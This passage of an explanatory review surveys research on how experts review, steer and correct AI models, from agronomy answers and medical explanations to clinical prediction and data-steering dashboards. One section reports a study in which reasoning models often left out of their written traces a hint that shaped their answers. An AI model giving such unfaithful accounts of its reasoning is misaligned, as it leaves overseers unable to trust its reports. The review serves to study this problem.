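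Reviewing each of the 200 responses took 30 to 60 minutes, or 100 to 200 hours in total. The reviewers labelled 57 responses incorrect. Contradictions within the model's logic made up only 6.0% of the error patterns they found. Recommendations for fertiliser or pesticide without a soil test (13.9%) and inaccurate advice about a particular crop (11.9%) were more common. A careful reader without training in agronomy could catch a contradiction, but would probably accept a fluent recommendation of a banned chemical.

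Reviewing all 51,800 responses in the full collection at 30 minutes each would take 25,900 hours, or about 14 years of full-time work. Zaremehrjerdi and colleagues therefore used one language model to turn the reviewers' comments into a rubric and a second to apply it to every response. This filter removed about 13.5% of the responses, although the reviewers had found 28.5% of their sample to be wrong. The researchers estimate that about 15% of the remaining responses are still incorrect. The method applied the experts' comments to far more responses than they could have read, but with considerably less accuracy.

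### Five ways to lay out an explanation

A better layout might make faults in a model's reasoning easier to find and correct. *What if you said that differently?* (Malaviya, Lee and colleagues, 2023) compared five formats for a model's explanation of its answer to a question about a text. One format only quoted relevant sentences. Another, the "annotated report", quoted phrases and gave an inference from each. The others were a step-by-step plan built from fixed operations, a list of smaller questions with answers, and a tree of yes-or-no questions.

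The software worked in two stages. A language model, GPT-3.5, read the text and the question and wrote an explanation. The same model then answered the question from the explanation alone. In symbols, with X for the text and question, R for the explanation and Y for the answer, the method assumes that

P(Y, R | X) = P(Y | R) × P(R | X)

where R includes the question. Because the second stage can't see the text, a correction to the explanation has a direct route to the answer. The model can still draw on what it learned in training, so the explanation may not contain everything behind the answer.

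Malaviya and colleagues recruited people online with at least a bachelor's degree. Some corrected explanations about general texts, and others, all healthcare workers, corrected explanations about medical research summaries. Participants used an interface to give feedback in four parts: the error's location, its type, a description, and a suggested repair. They could not reveal the right answer.

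One medical question asked whether vitamin D deficiency is related to osteochondritis dissecans, a joint disorder. The model had inferred that the deficiency plays a role because patients had low vitamin D levels. With the annotated report, the feedback identified step 3 as an incorrect inference, explained that low levels among patients don't show that the deficiency causes the disease, and suggested considering a control group. With quotations alone, the inference wasn't visible, so the feedback was that the information was insufficient. With the tree, the feedback was only that the model must have made a wrong inference somewhere and taken the wrong branch.

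GPT-3.5 then revised each explanation to follow the feedback and answered again. The table shows how often the new answer was right. The last column shows how often the researchers judged that the revised explanation incorporated the feedback.

| Format | Right answer, general texts | Right answer, medical texts | Feedback incorporated, medical texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations only | 29.7% | 15.0% | 71.0% |
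| Annotated report | 38.3% | 20.4% | 63.0% |
| Plan with fixed operations | 38.6% | 8.7% | 55.8% |
| Smaller questions | 36.5% | 14.3% | 59.1% |
| Yes-or-no tree | 37.5% | 17.1% | 69.5% |

On general texts, all four formats that showed some reasoning did better than quotations alone. On medical texts, the annotated report did best and the rigid plan did worst. This is probably because a point like "the study had no control group" is easy to write as a free-text inference but hard to express as a fixed operation. The paper uses a lenient threshold for statistical significance (p < 0.1), so the smaller differences are uncertain.

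Participants found quotations the easiest format to correct because it is simple to say that something is missing. But their feedback on quotations was the least effective on general texts and only moderately effective on medical ones. How easy experts find a format to correct is therefore a poor guide to whether their corrections will work.

The repair rates are low partly because the researchers chose cases that the model had got wrong in all five formats. When they used cases it had got wrong in only three, the annotated report again did best on medical texts, repairing 45.2%. Even so, the rates on the harder medical cases are strikingly low. The medical questions have three possible answers (yes, no and maybe), and the model's first answer was always wrong, so picking one of the other two at random would have been right half the time. The model often changed its explanation as asked without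 reaching the right conclusion. Current models would probably do better, but a project that counts only how often they incorporate feedback could still miss wrong conclusions.

The format also affects the model's accuracy before anyone corrects it. On general texts, GPT-3.5's answer exactly matched the reference answer 70.3% of the time without an explanation and 60.3% with an annotated report. On medical texts, the figures were 69.3% without an explanation, 70.2% with the annotated report and 46.7% with the tree.

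In a second experiment, 84 people rated explanations for correct answers. They found annotated reports among the easiest to understand and trust, and valued quotations and depth of reasoning most. But because they saw no wrong answers, their ratings can't show whether a format helps people recognise good reasoning or makes any reasoning look good. Neither experiment asked anyone to find a faulty step behind a right answer, which is what the doctor in the clinic would have to do.

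### Traces that people can fold, branch and edit

Traces can now run to thousands of words, and few experts will read them in full for every case. Software can hide detail until the reader asks for it, or show which steps depend on which. In an experiment with 125 people, the error detection rate was 73.5% with an ordinary written trace, 80.6% with interactive text, 82.5% with the reasoning presented as a program, and 85.6% with it presented as a graph. Interactive text therefore gave more than half of the improvement seen with the graph. A language model generated these interfaces from its own traces, so an expert would still need access to the original in case the conversion left something out.

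An expert who can read a trace easily still needs a way to correct it. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) describes Hippo, a prototype that displays a trace as a tree and lets the user edit its steps before the model writes its final output. In the clinic example, the doctor could replace the faulty step with a calculation that uses the share of patients who are sick. The final answer for the clinic would still be 90%, but the corrected reasoning would give 8.3% if she reused it in the screening programme.

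*Criticality*, a system from the software company Tableau, divides reasoning into parts such as purpose, assumptions and implications. It also looks for evidence on each claim and labels it supporting, neutral or contradictory. Thirteen people used Criticality and ChatGPT 5 Pro, a reasoning model with an ordinary chat interface. With Criticality, they found it easier to steer and repair the decision process, and they gave better reasons in writing for their decisions. However, the developers were testing their own product, and better written reasoning doesn't guarantee that the decisions themselves improved.

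### Readers who already agree with the answer

Seeing a model's reasoning can also make people less careful. Park, Deng and colleagues introduced errors into vision-language models' explanations of their moral judgements and varied the tone. People tended to trust the model when they agreed with its conclusion, and kept relying on it even when the reasoning was flawed. A confident tone made them less likely to notice errors and did not reduce their reliance on the model.

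This applies in the clinic, where the doctor may know from experience that nine in ten of her patients with a positive result have the disease, so she has little reason to examine the step that leads to 90%. An interface could hide the answer until she has judged the steps, or have her work out the next step before showing it. Both would take more of her time, and neither would help if she would make the same error as the model.

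### Eight experts steer a scoring system

Reading one trace at a time also makes it hard to spot a fault that slightly affects many cases. *Who's Keeping Score?* (Chopra, Shankar and colleagues, 2026) presents Attune, a system that scores a whole collection of texts and summarises the reasons as criteria and rules. A clinician could use it to score simulated patients by the severity of their injuries.

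A language model, GPT-4.1, first compares pairs of patients and gives reasons for each choice. The software combines these reasons into criteria, such as whether a patient is unresponsive. It then chooses scores that minimise

Σ wᵢvᵢ

where vᵢ is 1 if the scores contradict comparison i and 0 if they don't. The weight wᵢ is twice as large for a tie as for a win. Suppose the model judges patient A to be worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A. No set of scores can satisfy all three comparisons, so the software accepts one contradiction.

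Next, the software looks for conditions that distinguish each group of patients with the same score. If 80% of the patients with a score of 4 are unresponsive, compared with 10% of all others, unresponsiveness is eight times as common in that group. The software combines such conditions into rules, which it shows to the expert.

Eight experts in healthcare, law, education and AI evaluation tried Attune in 60-minute sessions, spending 35 to 40 minutes of each on a scoring task from their own field. They started by reading a few texts and comparing their own judgements with the scores, then used direct manipulation and chat for different purposes.

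| Action | What the experts used it for |
|---|---|
| Give a text their own score | To check whether later changes brought the system closer to their judgement |
| Add or delete a criterion | To fill gaps, such as a patient's age, or remove criteria that overlapped or were too specific |
| Drag a text to another score | To set an example, such as the best essay in the collection |
| Change the spread of scores | To separate the strongest or most urgent cases from the rest |
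| Write to the chat assistant | To change a rule or the scores of a whole group |

Several experts combined the two. One selected a lease with heavy penalties and told the assistant to give all such agreements the lowest score, and the software turned this instruction into a rule. The assistant showed a plan before changing anything, and participants said this made the results feel predictable.

The criteria also revealed a possible bias that a single essay would not have shown. One participant clicked on two criteria and saw that essays about the benefits of computers scored 8, while essays about their harms scored 7. The same participant spent time trying to work out what the model counted as a "relevant example". An emergency surgeon wanted more complex rules, because altered consciousness matters more after an alcohol overdose than after an injury. A teaching assistant would have preferred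 to add and subtract points.

Participants rated both the quality of the scores and their sense of control at 4.0 out of 5 on average. But all of them used Attune, so the study can't show whether they would have done better or worse by editing an ordinary prompt.

Chopra and colleagues compared Attune with automatic prompt improvement, using simulated user feedback. With written scoring guidelines, Attune gave the same score as the experts for 86% of patients and 58% of essays, compared with 78% and 41% for the improved prompts. But the researchers translated the guidelines into Attune's criteria themselves, which may explain part of this advantage. Feedback didn't always help. Attune's accuracy fell from 60% to 58% when the researchers gave it the correct distribution of patient scores.

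### Switching off a feature to test a suspicion

An image classifier doesn't produce written reasoning, so an expert needs another way to examine how it reached its answer. A heatmap or box can show which part of an image a claim is based on, although heatmaps can be wrong. *MuCHEx* (2025), a debugging tool for classifiers that sort objects into nested categories, combines a chat with images the user can explore. Nested categories can help an expert locate a mistake: if a classifier labels a gull as a sparrow, the expert can check whether it went wrong at "bird", at "waterbird" or only at the species.

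Labarta, Dreyer and colleagues (2026), in *From Attribution to Action*, let people intervene inside CLIP, the image-text model that Clarify also uses. Their software breaks the model's internal representation of an image into components that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as "woman" or "text". For each component, it calculates

R = a × ∂y/∂a

where a is how strongly the component responds to the image, and ∂y/∂a is how steeply the output y changes with that response. A component with a response of 4 and a slope of 0.5 has an R of 2. The user can then change the response with a slider, m:

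a′ = a × (1 + m)

Setting m to −1 switches the component off, and setting it to 1 doubles its response. R has the same weakness as an input gradient, but the user can avoid it by moving the slider and rerunning the model. In a demonstration by the researchers, a medical version of CLIP misclassified a photograph of a melanoma when the word "regular" was printed over it. Switching off a component that responds to text restored the correct diagnosis.

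The eight interviewees were machine-learning researchers and engineers, so they knew about models but weren't specialists in the subject of the images. In one task, text in an image misled the classifier. In the other, replacing a man with a woman led it to predict a lower-status job. Participants first examined the components without the slider, then with it.

All eight participants corrected both mistakes, in an average of 2.1 attempts for the text and 1.5 for the gender bias. Most switched off suspicious components, and only two tried strengthening the right ones. Labarta and colleagues note that the interface lists the components behind the wrong prediction first, which may have encouraged participants to switch them off. Before using the slider, two participants expressed strong trust in the explanations because they seemed plausible. Afterwards, six based their trust on how the model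 had responded.

The slider always came second, so practice may explain some of the change. The mistakes were also easy to guess from the images. One participant fixed the text problem in four attempts without recognising what was wrong. Only one of the eight participants understood what the slider did to a component.

Moving the slider corrects only one prediction, as does changing a value in a concept bottleneck model. Three participants warned that a successful correction might not work on other images, and three warned that changing one component could affect others. One participant suggested showing a score next to each local correction for its effect on the whole model. A radiologist would need something like this score before using the slider for more than testing a suspicion.

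### Does the trace show what produced the answer?

The main objection to checking written traces is that they may not show how the model reached its answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic tested this by adding hints to multiple-choice questions. If a model switched to the answer in the hint, the hint had probably influenced it, so an accurate trace should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. An expert reading those traces would usually have seen a plausible argument with no sign of the hint. Newer models have replaced both, and their rates may differ.

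tianpan.co (2026), an engineering blog, uses this test to argue against presenting traces to ordinary users as explanations. It accepts that they are useful to developers who are debugging a prompt. Chopra and colleagues are similarly cautious about Attune. They describe the model's stated reasons as rationalisations after the fact, which can serve as handles for steering but don't reveal the cause of a score.

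An expert can sometimes use a trace without knowing whether its steps produced the model's answer. A reader can check a mathematical proof without knowing how its author thought of it. Likewise, the doctor can see that the model's step about positive results is false. If she needs a sound argument for a decision about one patient, checking the written steps is enough, provided they include everything the argument depends on.

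The reply is much weaker if she wants to predict or correct the model's answers to other cases. If the model reached 90% in some other way, correcting the written step may not change its next answer. Training on step labels can likewise improve the steps a model writes without ensuring that it relies on them.

Designers can partly avoid the problem by making the answer depend on what the expert corrects. Malaviya and colleagues did this by hiding the original text from the model when it answered. In Attune, the rules at first only describe scores the software has already assigned. Once an expert edits a rule, the software must give every matching text the score she chose, even if the original rule poorly described the model's reasons.

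When the answer doesn't depend on the written steps, the expert can test the model by changing the case. The doctor could ask the same question with 1% of patients sick instead of half. If the answer is still 90%, it doesn't depend on how common the disease is, whatever the model wrote in the trace.

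## What happens when specialists use these interfaces in their own work?

A nurse who has never trained a model can see that a patient record with a body mass index of zero must be wrong. In *EXMOS*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and colleagues (2024) built an interface that lets healthcare workers use this kind of knowledge to change the data a model learns from. The model predicted diabetes from eight measurements, including glucose, insulin and age, and its data came from 768 Pima Indian women. The researchers chose this dataset because of its faults, including many suspicious zeros and extreme values.

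Participants could correct the data in two ways. With manual control, they switched measurements on or off and used sliders to set upper and lower limits, for example to leave out patients over 80. Moving one slider could affect hundreds of records, much like a written rule. With automated correction, the software listed statistical problems, such as outliers or pairs of measurements that carry much the same information, and participants chose which ones it should fix. The software then retrained the model and showed its new accuracy.

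### Which explanations helped people improve the data

Bhattacharya and colleagues compared three dashboards. The first described the training data, including the distribution of each measurement, the number of extreme values and the overall quality of the data. The second listed the model's most important measurements and its main decision rules. The third showed all of this information.

The 70 participants were healthcare assistants, paramedics, trainees and nurses who had cared for people with diabetes. All but seven were under 30. Each saw one dashboard, assigned at random, and had 15 minutes to raise the model's accuracy above its starting value of 80%.

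| Dashboard | People who raised accuracy | Manual attempts that raised it | Automated attempts that raised it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 59.25% | 64% | 43% |
| Model | 40% | 46% | 34% |
| Both | 88.8% | 75% | 59% |

People who saw both kinds of explanation ended with significantly more accurate models than either of the other groups. The difference between the data and model dashboards was not significant. The paper probably has the sizes of these two groups swapped. It reports 59.25% for the data group of 25 people and 40% for the model group of 27, but 59.25% is 16 out of 27 and 40% is 10 out of 25. The percentages are probably with the right groups, since the data dashboard also did better in the other columns.

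Participants spent longer examining the combined dashboard and rated the task as significantly more work with it. But they then needed less time for each successful manual change, with the mouse over the controls for about 15 seconds, compared with 18 for the data dashboard and 42 for the model dashboard.

Interviews with 30 other healthcare workers help explain the results. Sixteen of them indicated that explanations of the model were not enough on their own. A nurse already knows that glucose is important, and a chart showing this doesn't help her see that some of the records are faulty. One participant who saw the extreme values wondered why there were so many zeros, and suspected a fault in the system rather than something unusual about the patients.

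### Manual control against automated correction

Everyone in that study could use both ways of correcting the data, so the study could not fairly compare them. In *Importance of User Control in Data-Centric Steering for Healthcare Experts*, Bhattacharya, Stumpf and Verbert (2025) gave half the participants only manual control and the other half only automated correction. They recruited 74 doctors, nurses and paramedics online, some still in training and all with experience of treating diabetic patients. Everyone saw the combined dashboard and had ten minutes to improve a similar diabetes model.

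With manual control, 84% of participants raised the model's accuracy, compared with 67% of those with automated correction, a difference of about six people. Manual attempts also succeeded more often (71% compared with 51%).

The paper gives no average gain in percentage points, but its Mann–Whitney U statistic gives some idea of the size of the advantage. Each group had 37 people, so there are 1,369 ways to pair a person from one group with a person from the other. For accuracy, U is the number of pairs in which the person with manual control had the more accurate model, with a tie counting as half. It was 1,054, or 77% of the pairs.

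People with manual control clicked the mouse more. They had the higher count in 78% of all possible pairings with people from the other group (U = 1,073). The groups didn't differ significantly in how long they kept the mouse over the controls or how often they retrained the model. Everyone had ten minutes, so the experiment didn't measure how much longer careful manual correction would take without a time limit.

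### Higher accuracy and better data

Both studies asked participants to make accuracy as high as possible and let them try several settings. Some settings score higher by luck. Suppose a change with no real effect still raises the score 40% of the time. After three such changes, the chance that at least one has beaten the starting score is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. It would be fairer to test the final model on patients whose results were not used to choose the settings.

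Luck alone is unlikely to explain why manual control did better in the 2025 experiment, because the two groups retrained their models about equally often. But manual control offers many more possible settings, which gives people more ways to find one that does well by chance.

A higher score can also hide damage to the data. An extremely high glucose reading could be a typing error or come from a severely ill patient. Removing it makes the data look cleaner in both cases, but if the reading was real, the model has lost an example of a patient who needs an accurate prediction. Some nurses and doctors might recognise the difference, but others might delete the record because the dashboard flagged it. One participant in the 2024 interviews trusted the system more after removing the extreme values.

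Of the ten interviewees who saw only the model dashboard, six worried that a wrong change would lead to poor predictions. One proposed that individuals suggest changes and a group of nurses and doctors approve or decline them. Bhattacharya and colleagues recommend this kind of review, along with a way to undo any change.

These results apply to tables of measurements. Medical images have no columns that an expert could switch off. Outlining images with a model's help saves doctors time on some tasks but not others. None of these studies had the same clinicians correct one model both in writing and by marking images, so they can't show which form of feedback suits clinicians better.

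### From a clinician's comment to a prompt or a line of code

Clinicians can also say what is wrong and let someone else operate the controls. *Human-AI Co-design for Clinical Prediction Models* (Feng, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes two projects at the University of California, San Francisco, that worked this way. One predicted which children with a head injury had a traumatic brain injury. The other predicted which adults would develop acute kidney injury after general surgery.

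A language model read patients' notes and proposed yes-or-no questions, such as whether the patient had lost consciousness. The software fitted a simple model that gave each answer a positive or negative weight, and replaced a question whenever it found one that predicted better. After each round, a clinician met with data scientists to review the questions, the weights and the patients for whom the model had predicted wrongly. The data scientists turned the comments into new prompts, changes to the data or new code.

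Feng and colleagues measured performance with the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and the brain-injury model started at 0.92.

| What the team noticed | What the data scientists changed | AUC afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The model used brain bleeds, which doctors usually discover only from a scan, and a question about what staff had written in the notes | Removed patients who already had scan results and reworded the prompts to ask about the patient | 0.90 |
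| A normal score on a coma scale raised the predicted risk | Added code that required each answer to push the risk in the medically expected direction | 0.90 |
| The AUC was 0.93 at one hospital campus but 0.71 at the other | Gave the two campuses equal weight | 0.91 |

Many of the children had come from another hospital with a diagnosis already in their notes, and the model's predictions relied partly on those diagnoses. The first correction removed this unfair advantage, which lowered the AUC. Someone who looked only at the AUC would have kept the faulty version. The last correction raised the AUC to 0.80 at the campus where the model had performed worse, without lowering it at the other.

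The correction for the coma scale shows how much a comment can change when it is turned into software. The team objected that some weights contradicted clinical intuition. The data scientists turned this objection into a general rule that used the language model's medical knowledge to set the expected direction for every question. Such a rule would catch a model that treats asthma as protection against pneumonia, but it would also reject a real but surprising effect.

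In the kidney project, the team pointed out that the prompts covered only the patient, although the type of operation often matters more. Adding surgical risks raised the AUC from 0.60 to 0.70. The team then objected that two clinicians might answer some of the questions differently for the same patient. The data scientists required each question to include precise examples, so "tachycardia" (a fast heartbeat) became a heart rate above 100 beats per minute or palpitations. They also added medications to the prompts, and the AUC rose to 0.73.

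On patients from a later period, the three versions scored 0.61, 0.77 and 0.76. The final round made the questions clearer but didn't improve predictions for these patients.

Each round took the teams one to two hours of review and feedback, and three or four rounds were enough, so a whole model took three to eight hours. That is a modest expense even at a specialist's rate of pay. But each team had only one clinician, and no comparison team went through the same rounds without one. Some of the improvement may have come from the data scientists, who would probably have noticed the gap between the campuses themselves. No one has yet tested the models on new patients during routine care.

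### When a typed answer leaves out the reasoning

In a meeting, people can ask what an expert means, which they can't do with a text box. *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation* (Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues, 2026) is a 12-week study of a university team building a chatbot to advise instructors on their teaching. The experts were consultants who normally gave this advice in person. One of the researchers joined the team and attended its daily meetings.

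The developers first wanted to record real consultations, but recording could have discouraged instructors from speaking freely. They staged four conversations instead, but these produced too little material and took too much work to clean up. Finally, they built a simulator in which a language model played an instructor with a problem and an expert typed the advice. Eighteen experts produced more than 130 conversations this way.

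Typing made the data easier to use but less complete. The experts said their short written responses didn't fully express their teaching expertise. For example, a consultant might suggest group work because of something an instructor said earlier about a quiet class, but the transcript would record only the suggestion. The simulator also gave the experts little context and repeated similar problems. One expert could manage only two or three conversations in a 15-to-20-minute session and thought speaking would hold their attention longer.

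The developers decided that 130 conversations were too few for fine-tuning, so they generated 1,000 synthetic ones modelled on the experts' examples. They had no time to evaluate these before using them. The chatbot was therefore unlikely to learn any reasoning missing from the typed answers, unless the language model happened to generate it correctly.

Experts also helped write the criteria that a second language model would use to score the chatbot. In three 90-minute workshops, they edited a draft and compared the automatic scores with their own judgements. Some found it hard to remember that they were judging the criteria and not the chatbot. Szymanski and colleagues report that the experts made only minor edits because they couldn't change a criterion and immediately see new scores. One expert asked for a way to do this.

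The team then asked experts to rate whole conversations and justify each rating. This quickly proved too tedious, so the developers did the rating themselves, believing they had learned how the experts would judge. That saved time, but the ratings were now based on the developers' impression of the experts' views instead of coming directly from the experts.

Szymanski and colleagues suggest asking experts to think aloud or demonstrate their work, which could capture more of their reasoning. They observed only one team and did not test whether a chatbot trained on spoken explanations would give better advice.

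### When experts disagree about the standard

Specialists can give conflicting feedback because they do different jobs. One participant in the 2024 diabetes interviews said that some hormone specialists might consider insulin an important measurement, while nurses don't. If a nurse switches insulin off and a hormone specialist switches it back on, the software can't determine which of them is right for the patients in question, even by averaging their choices.

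Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Constraint-Driven Context Engineering*, found similar differences in meetings where clinicians from several disciplines planned a patient's care. Even clinicians in the same discipline could disagree because they had treated different patients. The researchers' software therefore had to show how each recommendation in a care plan followed from evidence in the patient's record and a medical guideline. Clinicians who disagree can then see whether they dispute the record, the guideline or whether the guideline applies.

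The software also flagged a mistake in a patient's record, and a clinician confirmed it. The record suggested that the patient was waiting for the result of a government bowel cancer test, but the patient was outside the age range in which the government sends the test automatically.

Disagreement can also reveal that the standard is unclear. Xu and colleagues worked with an audit office that wanted to predict which local councils were at risk of financial distress. They had data on 128 councils, with about 572 yearly indicators, and used auditors' past assessments as the labels. The first model exposed inconsistencies in those assessments. The auditors reviewed them and realised they had been combining two kinds of risk: a shortage of cash now and an inability to pay their way in the long term.

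The example below, which uses invented councils, shows why such labels are hard to learn from. One auditor judges a council's distress by its current cash and the other by its long-term finances.

| Council | Short of cash now? | Losing money in the long term? | First auditor | Second auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | Safe | Safe |
| B | Yes | No | At risk | Safe |
| C | No | Yes | Safe | At risk |
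| D | Yes | Yes | At risk | At risk |

Neither auditor has made a mistake, but they agree on only two of the four councils, which gives a kappa of 0, no better than chance. A third auditor could break the ties on B and C, but the result would depend on which kind of risk that auditor was judging. If the office asks about cash and long-term finances separately, both auditors can give the same answers for every council.

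After seeing the first model's results, the real auditors revised their criteria and supplied more data. Xu and colleagues report that the next model agreed with the auditors more closely, but give no figures. Because the criteria had changed, closer agreement doesn't necessarily mean better predictions. A stronger test would check whether the councils identified by the new criteria later ran into financial trouble.

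The case shows why a team shouldn't treat an expert's old labels as permanently correct. If the team had penalised the model for every disagreement with the auditors, it would have trained the model to reproduce their confusion. When the standard changes, someone also has to reassess the old cases, or the training data will mix labels based on the old and new standards.

### Does giving feedback make people trust a model more?

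*Soliciting Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback for Interactive Machine Learning Reduces User Trust* (2020) reports an experiment with a simulated object detector in which giving feedback lowered people's trust in the model and their estimate of its accuracy, whether or not the model improved. Ragan (2026), in *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters*, reports the same effect for tasks with an objectively correct answer.

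*No Explainability without Accountability* (Smith-Renner, Fan and colleagues, 2020) reports more mixed results from two experiments, each with 180 crowd workers. Participants reviewed 20 emails that a model had sorted into "hockey" or "baseball". Some gave no feedback, some confirmed or corrected the label, and others named the three words that should have mattered most. Half the participants also saw the three words that had most influenced the model.

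The first experiment used a weak model that was 76.5% accurate. Both kinds of feedback raised trust, but seeing the words the model picked lowered it, probably because many were poorly chosen. People who named important words also gave lower estimates of the model's accuracy than people who gave no feedback. In the second experiment, the model was 94.4% accurate, and people who had to name words without seeing the model's picks trusted it less than people who gave no feedback and saw no explanation.

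Looking for errors may make people notice more of them, which would explain why giving feedback can make a model seem less accurate. Being able to correct errors may also make them less frustrating. The effect on trust could depend on which of these matters more in a particular task.

People's feedback was useful even when giving it made the model look worse to them. Smith-Renner and colleagues applied the feedback to the weak model after the first experiment. Corrected labels raised its average accuracy to 83.6%, and the suggested words raised it to 86.2%.

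Healthcare workers in the 2025 diabetes experiment reported slightly more trust after correcting the data, but the change wasn't significant with either manual or automated correction. Everyone gave feedback, so the experiment can't show how their trust would have changed without it. Their trust also wasn't significantly linked to the accuracy of the model they ended up with.

Lower trust can be appropriate. If a model is wrong about one patient in five, a doctor who has noticed its errors should rely on it less than one who hasn't. A trust questionnaire can't distinguish this justified caution from unfair suspicion, so researchers would have to check whether doctors accept the model's correct predictions and reject its wrong ones.

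People may also expect too much from their corrections. In the experiment with the weak model, 82% of those who gave feedback thought the model would now correctly label an email it had previously got wrong, compared with 53% of those who gave none. A radiologist who corrects a report might also assume that the model won't repeat the mistake, although nobody has retrained it. The interface could show her whether the model has changed and how it now answers the same case.
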